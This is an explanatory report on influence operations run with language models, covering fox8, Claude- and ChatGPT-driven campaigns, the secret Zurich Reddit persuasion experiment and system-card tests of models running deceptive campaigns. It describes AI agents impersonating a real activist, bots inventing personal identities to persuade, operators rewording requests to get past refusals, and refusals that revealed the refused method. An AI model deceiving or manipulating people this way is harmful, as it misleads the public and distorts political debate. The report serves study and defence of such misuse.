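Detectors of the time did badly. Botometer, which considers over 1,000 features of an account, rated nearly all the bots as human. This isn't surprising, since it was trained before ChatGPT came out. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave scores near zero even to the tweets with ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's own classifier was more useful. By averaging its scores over an account's tweets, Yang and Menczer could separate fox8 from human accounts with an F1 score of 0.84. But the word "amen" alone scored above the cut-off they used, which also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring ones, only a few looked suspicious.

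Newer detectors do much better on whole accounts than on single tweets. The best one in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* had an AUROC of 0.72 on single fox8 tweets but 0.989 when it averaged the scores of each account's tweets.

It is unclear how many people fox8 reached. The 2023 paper gives no figures for likes or views, and the average account had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts. The paper doesn't support Menczer's claim, in an essay in Stuff (2026), that the bots tricked X's recommendation algorithm and gained "significant numbers of followers and influence".

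### The election network

*Digital Yard Signs*, by Linvill and Warren of Clemson University (2024), describes at least 686 accounts that had written over 130,000 posts on X by September 2024, all of them replies to other users' posts. The paper gives the start date as March in its summary but 23 January in its main text.

The accounts had European-sounding names and often used pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols or traditional families. They supported Trump, attacked Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, and targeted four Democratic Senate candidates. They also took sides in two Republican primaries, posting over 1,200 times about a Senate race in Ohio and over 2,800 times about a House race in Arizona. The candidates they supported lost both races. The posts mostly expressed opinions and rarely contained outright falsehoods. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make these opinions look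 more popular than they were. Many other replies were about sport, probably as camouflage.

The researchers consider a foreign government unlikely and a domestic campaign possible, but nobody has publicly identified the operator.

Few people reacted to the posts. By mid-September, the network had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one like for every 42 posts. The accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But a typical reply got several dozen views because it appeared under a post that already had readers. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would total about 4 million views, though some may have come from the same people.

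The network first used a model from OpenAI. On 7 May, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by offering help from "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June, the operator switched to Dolphin, a family of open models with fewer restrictions that also appeared on Chirper.ai. Dolphin still refused occasionally, but more often it added a note explaining how the reply followed its instructions, and the program posted the note too.

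### Reconstructing the prompts

Nobody outside the two operations has seen their code, so the table shows the most likely design of each, inferred from the leaked messages and the accounts' behaviour.

| | Fox8 | Election network |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Cryptocurrency fan on the profile; probably little or none in the prompt (inferred) | Conservative on the profile; right-wing perspective in the prompt (leaked) |
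| What the model read | Probably the tweet it was answering (inferred) | The post it was answering (leaked) |
| Memory | No sign of any | Probably none (inferred) |
| What triggered a reply | Probably a random draw (inferred); how it chose the tweet is unknown | Probably a search for certain names and subjects (inferred) |

The evidence about fox8's prompts comes from messages its accounts posted by mistake. One account replied that, as an AI language model, it fortunately didn't have to pay taxes. A model firmly instructed to play a human cryptocurrency fan would be less likely to write this. In another leaked message, the model wrote that it couldn't browse Twitter or access specific tweets. The program had probably asked for a reply without including the tweet's text, perhaps sending only a link. The fox8 accounts sometimes chatted with one another, but this doesn't require memory, since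 a program can keep a conversation going by giving the model only the latest tweet.

Dolphin's notes are more informative. They describe instructions that called for a right-wing perspective, set a character limit, and ruled out subjects such as gambling in one case and Israel in another. According to one note, the reply repeated nothing from the original tweet, so the model must have seen that tweet. None of the published notes mentions a name, a life story or an earlier post. The character therefore probably existed only on the profile page, where someone had chosen banners to match the profile pictures.

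The accounts never responded when people answered them, so the program did not need to store the accounts' earlier replies. Their targets changed in waves. In May, for instance, the accounts attacked three Democratic senators over a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics. This would fit a program that searched for posts by or about people on a list that the operator updated.

Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) describes the campaign as seemingly autonomous. The writing was probably autonomous, but if the operator set the targets and a script found the posts, the campaign reached only the middle degree of automation.

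### Why replying is the easiest job

Replying is the simplest task for an LLM-driven bot because the post being answered supplies the topic. A bot writing an original post has to find its own, which may require news, a set of interests and a record of what it has already posted. The agents on Chirper.ai had to find their own topics, and they missed the Wagner mutiny. A reply bot would have mentioned the mutiny as soon as its program picked a post about it.

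The operator can still push their own message, as with the pandemic treaty, by adding it to the instructions. Everything the model needs then fits into one short prompt, and a bot that never continues a conversation can handle each reply separately. Most people who see the reply probably never open the account's profile, so they won't notice that it has posted only replies.

However, a platform can notice this easily, and the lack of memory may also make the text easier to detect. When the models in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* received similar past conversations of the person they were imitating, the best detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.953. Like the agents on Moltbook, a reply bot is vulnerable to prompt injection.

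### What the leaks missed

Both programs published whatever the model returned, including errors such as refusals, which researchers could search for. An operator who checks the output first can remove them. DW quotes a researcher who studied another AI-driven network aimed at the US elections and concluded from its many mistakes that nobody was reading the tweets before they were posted. Searching for such mistakes finds only careless operators, so any count based on it is a lower bound. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" for this reason.

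The figure of 1,140 is a lower bound even for fox8, because it includes only accounts that had posted the phrase. Their recent tweets contained 1,205 self-revealing messages, or 1.06 per account. If a network had 10,000 accounts that posted such messages at random, and one in ten had done so at least once, those 1,000 accounts would average 1.05 messages each, almost the same as fox8's average. So the 1,140 accounts could be a small minority of the network.

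Fox8 was probably smaller than 10,000 accounts, though. An average account had 74 followers, of which only 14 were among the 1,140 known accounts. Even if all the other followers were undiscovered fox8 bots, and the bots followed one another evenly, the network would have had about 6,000 accounts.

Other careless operators were active at the same time. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts that posted the phrase were bots, as the hand-checked sample suggests, there were about 2,200 bots, nearly twice as many as the researchers assigned to fox8. This estimate is rough because the sample was small.

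Self-revealing tweets also give a distorted picture of the bots' purpose. In 81% of fox8's self-revealing tweets, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely lead to refusals, so they seldom show up in these tweets, and most of the operator's prompts may have been harmless.

### How common are such accounts now?

Yang and Menczer believed in 2023 that LLM-driven bots were still rare on Twitter. Such bots are clearly more common now, but nobody outside the platforms can say by how much. Menczer points out in Stuff that researchers have lost access to the data they would need, so they can't repeat the fox8 search.

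In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That is about 37 times the number of accounts found in fox8. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* adds that some spammers were using Grok, the model made by X's parent company. The accounts may not have belonged to one network or had a political purpose, and the figure excludes any that X failed to catch.

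X's larger totals are less helpful because they don't separate LLM-driven accounts from other bots. In April 2026, X's head of product said the company was suspending 208 bots a minute (Roboin, *X may continue its ban wave*, 2026). At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 a day, or 109 million a year. LBC reports 800 million suspensions in one year, so the two figures must cover different periods or kinds of account.

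*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) gives an independent estimate for Reddit, but it counts texts instead of accounts. The researchers looked for machine-generated comments in 51 communities between 2022 and 2024 and found few overall. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, in r/teenagers, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. Many of these comments may have come from people who used ChatGPT to help them write. Some are probably false positives, since the data begin almost a year before ChatGPT's release and the researchers describe the share in r/teenagers as high in every period they analysed.

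The study could also have missed most reply bots. To avoid false positives, La Cava and colleagues counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which excluded 76% of the comments they had collected. Both networks on X wrote much shorter replies.

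## Influence operations run with Claude and ChatGPT

In the two reply networks on X, a script probably found the posts and the language model only wrote the replies. Claude had a larger role in an operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, and Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts.

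The operator sold this as a service to clients in several countries outside the United States who wanted to promote different political messages. Anthropic considers the messages typical of state-affiliated campaigns but has not confirmed that a government was behind any of them.

### When the model chooses the action

Each account had a persona with a clear political leaning. Candid.Technology reports that the operation kept and updated records of each persona's attributes, past engagement and the themes it promoted. Claude judged other people's posts in light of the persona and the client's aims, chose an action, and wrote any comment in a suitable language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the pictures. The operation therefore seems to have had all four inputs of a fully equipped LLM-driven bot, with the engagement history serving as memory.

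Meliorator's operators had to pick a prepared scenario for their accounts. Letting a model choose saves a lot of work. If 100 accounts each see 50 posts a day, a person making those 5,000 decisions at ten seconds each would need almost 14 hours.

Accounts run by a model can also be more selective than scripted ones. Suppose a client wants support for a new port. A script that searches for the word "port" will reply to a news report about the project, a tourist's photo of the harbour and a joke about port wine. A model can comment on the news report, like the photo and ignore the joke. An account that likes holiday photos and only sometimes argues about politics looks more like one run by a person.

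The mix of likes, shares and comments can also vary between personas, but it was much the same across the fox8 accounts. The accounts run by Claude may still have shared habits, because the same base model made the choices for all of them. Without figures for how often Claude chose each action, outsiders can't tell whether a detector could have used those habits.

The design's drawback for the operator is that even a like, which leaves no text for a detector to analyse, starts with a request to Anthropic. The prompt has to include enough about the persona and its politics for the model to decide whether to like the post.

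Anthropic calls this kind of system semi-autonomous. People still found the clients and set the political goals, and the program controlled which posts Claude saw.

### Tens of thousands of contacts, but nothing viral

The bots engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. The first figure seems to count every real account that a bot interacted with, perhaps only by liking a post. It doesn't measure how many people replied or changed their minds. Even a low rate of activity could produce it. If the total was 30,000, each of 100 bots would have interacted with 300 real accounts on average, or three a day for 100 days.

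According to Anthropic, the operator aimed for sustained engagement rather than going viral, and promoted moderate political views. This makes the operation hard to rate on the Breakout Scale, the usual measure of an influence operation's impact. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. An operation rates higher if it appears on more platforms, gets into mainstream media, or leads to a policy response or a call to violence.

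*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but not for ones like this, which don't depend on wide exposure. An account could spend months in friendly contact with a few hundred people, influence some of them, and still get a low rating. That criticism is fair, though there is no evidence that this operation's accounts influenced anyone.

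### "High Five": comments in bulk

In other operations, people made the decisions and the model mostly supplied text. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes a campaign that promoted Philippine President Bongbong Marcos. OpenAI connected the campaign to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company.

The operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for large batches of comments on each theme, in English and Taglish (a mix of Tagalog and English). Most comments were ten words or shorter. They typically praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona".

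Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation had set up. On Facebook, the comments appeared under news reports from mainstream outlets with no apparent connection to the operation.

A comment written for a theme fits under almost any post on that theme, so this method works without a persona or memory. The comments are also short, which leaves a text detector very little text to analyze.

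The campaign published at least several thousand comments. None of the comments OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Two because it used more than one platform but there was little sign that real people picked up its content.

Likes are an imperfect measure here because a reader can notice that most comments favour the president and still not react to any of them. The operators' prompts show that they wanted to flood Facebook comment sections, but OpenAI thinks they succeeded partially at best.

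They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for their current client and future ones. A marketing firm can sell thousands of comments even if hardly anyone reads them, which may help explain why such campaigns continue despite poor results.

### "Data Center Bandwagon": Chinese operators posing as Americans

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company. OpenAI believes the company was working for provincial governments. The company's staff wrote their prompts in Chinese but asked for comments in English and Chinese, and posed online as Americans from various backgrounds.

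Their main message was that AI data centres were raising ordinary people's electricity bills. In one case, they started from a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. They had ChatGPT turn the report into comic strips and write comments blaming data centres for the rising prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted this material with links to genuine news stories.

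The operators also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer talk about American policy failures. If this had worked, a real person with an audience would have delivered the message, so the fake accounts would not have needed followers.

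ChatGPT's role was larger than in "High Five". Besides writing and illustrating posts, it edited the operators' work reports and helped them automate their workflow. The operators asked it for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. But OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT decided whether an account should like or ignore a post, which Claude did in the 2025 operation.

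OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It also found no evidence of such spread for a second group of accounts, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy. A related network on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

### The 200,000 accounts on X

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Around 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy in the United States. X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

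These accounts were plausibly connected to "Data Center Bandwagon", but nobody has established a link. Renée DiResta, who previously analysed such removals at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that OpenAI's case "looks like" part of the same network. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* treats the two cases as similar, not as one operation.

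Both sets of posts appeared on X, used cartoons, and argued that households were subsidising AI companies. But this argument is also common among real Americans, and two Chinese contractors with similar instructions could easily produce similar posts. Stronger evidence of a link would be a list of accounts that appear in both investigations, or shared registration data of the kind the FBI used to connect Meliorator's accounts.

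According to TechRadar, X didn't identify the operators, explain the connection to China, give figures for reach, or describe what the other accounts were doing, though TechRadar's headline mentions "thousands of followers". DiResta points out that the 200 accounts could have been a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. It is also unclear how many of the 200,000 accounts used a language model.

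The best evidence on their impact comes from Linvill, a researcher who helped expose the election network on X. According to DiResta, Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience.

Earlier operations also got little engagement. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta reports that they posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, got no likes at all. The most successful tweet got 31,303 likes and other reactions, so an average would have hidden how badly most tweets did.

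### Did China create the opposition to data centres?

DiResta argues that it did not. Many Americans have real concerns about electricity prices, water use and who benefits from AI, and foreign operations look for such existing divisions. Russian trolls joined arguments about race and policing that Americans were already having. OpenAI makes the same point about its own case.

The low engagement supports this view, since posts that hardly anyone saw can't have created a national controversy. The operators also based their posts on real news stories, so the subject was already in the news.

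An operation like this can still distort a debate if people overestimate it. DiResta writes that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and claiming they had manufactured the opposition. She warns against using foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss real opponents, a mistake some on the American left made about "Russian bots" after 2016. Both companies have a stake in the subject, and DiResta would have preferred outside researchers to examine the data.

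### Newer operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more cases from the preceding months. The table shows six of them, with Anthropic's ratings on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | What Claude did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | One |
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
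| Election platform in Malaysia | Built software to manage about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live conversations | Two |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts in fixed batches | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | Four |

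The Iranian case comes closest to an LLM-driven bot that replaces a particular person. The operators copied a real activist's Telegram account and told an AI agent running on Claude that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then talked about politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

Meliorator's operators had generally avoided private conversations like these. Besides the activist's posts, the Iranian network's agent had long-term memory files with approved sources, forbidden words and rules for managing accounts, so it could keep working without a person directing each session. People were still involved, and a committee reviewed some of the network's material.

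The operation in Malaysia used Claude mainly for engineering. A technology company in Istanbul used it to build a system that combined voter records and census data with control panels for the fake accounts. Users could set how many artificial views a politician's posts would get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. The system's own figures showed millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and artificial views don't show that anyone read the posts.

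Reach depended more on the distribution channel than on how much the model did. Claude only helped the Russian operation with writing and office work, but the operation got the highest rating of the nine because its material went out daily on an FM station that already had listeners.

The categories are a rough guide, though. The Bangladeshi operation rates higher than the Iranian one mainly because matching videos appeared on many channels and accounts across several platforms, even though Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience.

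### Testing a model on a whole campaign

In all these cases, people set the goals and did some of the work. Anthropic also tests how much of a campaign its models could run alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, defines two levels of risk:

- **Tier 1:** the model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors.
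- **Tier 2:** the model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

For the test, the model gets tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated platforms, and has to run a campaign for several simulated weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can act, so the model has to adapt its plans. The goal in one scenario is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to find and inflame divisions between groups in a country.

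Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. Higher levels have more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. The table gives the median score, out of 32, at the highest level. To measure what the models are capable of, Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to avoid harm.

| Helpful-only version | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
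|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model's helpful-only version was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on this test but more capable than Opus 5.

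Progress seems to have been fast. Anthropic introduced the first version of the test with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. According to hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the helpful-only model met 59.5% of the criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other, and still needed substantial human direction for most steps. Mythos 5.1 got 92% and 89% of the available points, but Anthropic had changed the method by then, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

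Anthropic nevertheless calls the Tier 2 result inconclusive, for two reasons. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. The campaign's targets were simulated users that also ran on Claude, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people trust the model and keep their new beliefs.

The test's reliance on simulated users is a serious weakness. People may not share a language model's taste in posts, so a campaign that appeals to Claude could fail to interest them. The real operations produced content easily, but most failed to find an audience, and a test without real people leaves out that step.

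The simulated platforms may also be easier to fool than real ones, which can link accounts by how people registered them. The results are good evidence that a model can plan and manage a campaign for weeks with little help, but much weaker evidence that the campaign would influence anyone.

With their normal safety training, the models refused to take part in either scenario. In the first version of the test, Mythos Preview refused from the start and completed almost none of the task.

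### What refusals achieve

The normally trained models' refusals in these tests make them look safer than they are in practice, because the harmful goal is explicit in the test. A real operator can ask for 50 short posts about electricity prices without mentioning that fake accounts will publish them. The Kenyan operator used the same workflow for political posts and shop advertisements, so many of the requests would have looked like ordinary marketing.

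In other tests, Mythos 5.1 handled single requests better than longer conversations. Anthropic gave the model 300 election-related requests that broke its rules, one at a time, and it responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them. In longer conversations, where a user could rephrase a request or build up to it gradually, it responded appropriately only 90% of the time. In one conversation, it repeatedly refused to create a list of supporters with made-up identities, but its refusals described how someone could make one.

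Newer models aren't always better at this. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations.

Operators often responded to a refusal by changing the request. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's documents as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it wrote many posts about data centres for the same group of accounts.

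These refusals prevented some of the worst content. A false accusation against a named person is more likely to get someone arrested than a vague one from an anonymous source. But refusals rarely stopped an operation, since most of the requests it needed to make were harmless on their own.

### What bans achieve

To find an operation, a provider has to look at many requests together. Anthropic searches automated summaries of many conversations for patterns of misuse, and uses classifiers to check individual requests and answers. When it finds an operation, it bans the accounts involved and shares what it has learned with other companies.

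Operators can easily get around bans for a while. OpenAI believes the people behind "High Five" tried several times to return. The Bangladeshi operator, apparently a single person, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. At 15 headlines and three stories per batch, that is about 100 batches, or three to four per account.

What providers learn from these operations may be more useful than the bans. Social media companies see an operation's posts and accounts, while a provider sees its plans, sometimes before the operation has published anything. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" had ChatGPT edit reports on their own objectives, and Iranian propagandists named their institutions in conversations with Claude. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about a user who had returned to its service after a ban. But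 providers can't follow content once it leaves their service, so they need data from social media companies to tell whether anyone saw it.

None of this works if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because there is no account to ban and no record for a provider to examine. Developers can also train such a model to refuse fewer requests. The election network on X had already switched from OpenAI's model to Dolphin in June 2024. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. OpenAI could not determine why the two Chinese groups it banned in 2026 had used ChatGPT instead.

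Operators probably use hosted models because they need no special hardware and the strongest ones are better at difficult tasks. If so, losing ChatGPT makes little difference to someone who needs ten-word comments, since a small open model can write them. A ban is more disruptive for an operator who relies on Claude to build and maintain software for 1,000 accounts.

The gap narrows as open-weight models improve. The helpful-only scores show roughly what an operator could do with an equally capable open model with its refusals removed. None of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used a model as strong as Mythos 5.1.

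The published cases also can't show how many operators have already switched to local models. Anthropic and OpenAI find people who use their own services, so their reports will not include an operation that runs entirely on a local model. Social media platforms can still find that operation because it needs accounts whatever model it uses.

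## Whether people notice the bots and are persuaded by them

Most of the influence operations exposed so far had almost no audience, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to a bot's comments. The best-known evidence comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

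Users of the forum post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. When a comment changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster can award it a "delta". Deltas are convenient for research on persuasion because they show publicly when people have changed their minds.

Sources disagree about the size of the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied the archive of the bots' comments that the moderators later released. It contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. The paper gives the number of accounts as 33 in one place and 34 in another. According to The Decoder, the bots wrote 1,783 comments.

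### How the bots wrote their replies

The researchers described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew. Their program skipped new posts if one model judged that answering them required knowledge of events after 2023. It randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions.

In the generic condition, the model received only the post's title and text. In the personalisation condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas. The other two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

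The program generated 16 candidate replies for each post. A model then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful or unethical.

Unusually, the prompt for these bots could include a profile of the target, while the draft mentions no persona for the account and no memory of its earlier comments. The models invented identities anyway. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity or life experience for the author. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* mentions a trauma victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts averaged 46 comments each, so some could easily have contradicted themselves, but few readers would have noticed because the comments were spread over so many threads.

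Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. Both were more common than in human counter-arguments on the forum. Their finding that 46% of comments "targeted" someone's identity is less informative, because the category includes comments that aren't about the person being answered. One example mentions teenagers, and another mentions American tourists.

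### What the draft found

The draft measures success by the share of comments that earned a delta. For the human baseline, the researchers counted direct replies to a post and credited each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion below it. The last column compares each condition with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

| | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Users it outperformed |
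|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The researchers also compared the bots with experts, meaning regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised replies outperformed 98.2% of these experts.

News coverage paid a lot of attention to the profiling, but the experiment provides no real evidence that it helped. The draft doesn't give the number of posts in each condition. If each had about 160, the standard error of the difference between the top two conditions is

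√(0.180 × 0.820/160 + 0.168 × 0.832/160) = 0.042

The difference is 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +9.5. Personalisation could have helped a lot, or hurt.

Studies disagree about whether personalization makes AI messages more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the recipient nor letting people interact with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier trial in which a model given personal information about its opponents changed their minds more than human debaters did, but lost much of this advantage without the information.

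More surprisingly, fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have halved the success rate. Deltas may depend little on a comment's style, or the mix of three models may have given the tournament better candidates.

### Problems with the design

The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 and discarded the other 583 because someone had since deleted them. This is a serious problem if posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts or have moderators remove them. In the table, the bots earned 70 deltas from 478 posts, an overall success rate of about 15%. If none of the discarded comments had earned a delta, the rate for all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%. That is still above the human baseline, but the baseline might also be lower if it included deleted posts, and the draft doesn't explain how they were treated in calculating it.

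The comparison with people wasn't randomised either. The program assigned posts at random to the three AI conditions, but nobody assigned people to write the human replies. Many of those replies were probably written quickly, while each AI comment was the best of 16. Comparing the AI with experienced users partly addresses this difference in effort, and the researchers report that the result held when they adjusted for how quickly a comment appeared. But experienced users also choose which posts to answer. To show that AI argues better than people, an experiment would need to assign similar posts at random to AI and to people who were trying hard.

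A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. People come to this forum willing to hear the other side, and they customarily thank someone who makes a good point. A poster might award a delta for a small correction and keep the same opinion overall. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed, and deltas don't measure the effect on other people who read the thread.

The draft also claims that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggests that AI botnets could therefore blend into online communities. But people who suspect a comment often ignore it, and the forum's rule against accusing other users of arguing in bad faith may have discouraged them from voicing suspicions.

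### The objections and the reply

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. "We think this was wrong," they wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, and they said the experiment's novelty did not excuse it. They objected to the lack of consent and the profiling, and argued that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to do the same.

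Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the company also began making formal legal demands. The researchers never gave their names, and the university declined to identify them, citing privacy.

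The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but according to Pursuit, the committee approved arguments based on values, and the project then went beyond that. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by the approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that telling people would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their reply appears in the moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025).

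The researchers had a reason not to disclose the experiment, because people who know they are in one may behave differently. But that doesn't explain why the bots needed to pose as trauma victims. A bot can argue about teachers' pay without claiming to be a teacher. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, because readers may have responded to an invented life story rather than to the argument. The researchers reviewed each comment and evidently didn't consider such stories unethical.

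### Can people recognise the bots?

Earlier experiments tested this more directly, with participants who had agreed to take part. For *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner set up a Mastodon server for both bots and people. The bots used ten personas and ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat or Claude. Participants knew the server had both kinds of account, but not how many of each. After each of three rounds, they judged which accounts were bots and which were human, and were right 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% if everyone had to choose between "human" and "bot". A bot's persona affected these judgements much more than its model did.

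Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, found that people were poor at recognizing AI-written posts, but that these posts could still make them uncomfortable. A reader may therefore feel uneasy about a post without concluding that a bot wrote it.

*Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), from the University of Southern California, also used a private Mastodon server. Five bots running on GPT-4 Turbo debated a fictional ballot proposal with college students, alongside five human facilitators. Each bot had a persona of about 100 words. Before acting, it read roughly the last 30 posts and its own notifications, and it could refer to earlier exchanges. The paper reports that the students failed to identify the bots, but it gives neither the number of students nor a rate of correct identification, so the study demonstrates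 the bots but doesn't measure how often people detect them.

Both Mastodon experiments used models that are now long out of date. A somewhat newer test, *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), showed people a real Reddit discussion next to an AI-generated one on the same subject. Participants mistook the AI version for the human one 39% of the time. They identified discussions generated by Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those generated by GPT-4o were significantly easier to recognise. The length of a discussion made no significant difference. Participants often said the AI discussions were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing.

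Those clues come from the models' default style, which an operator can change, so people who rely on them will probably do worse over time.

Message length and speed also affect how human a model seems. In the debate experiments described next, participants rated an AI as 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale when the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace.

### AI against debate champions

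Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, which the Zurich experiment did not do. They randomly paired people with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten British policy questions, without telling them which they had. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

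The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

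In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

After the debaters had studied their old conversations and practised against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical message length and speed, its lead disappeared. The limits cut its messages from 294 words to 55 and slowed its replies from less than a second to about a minute and a half.

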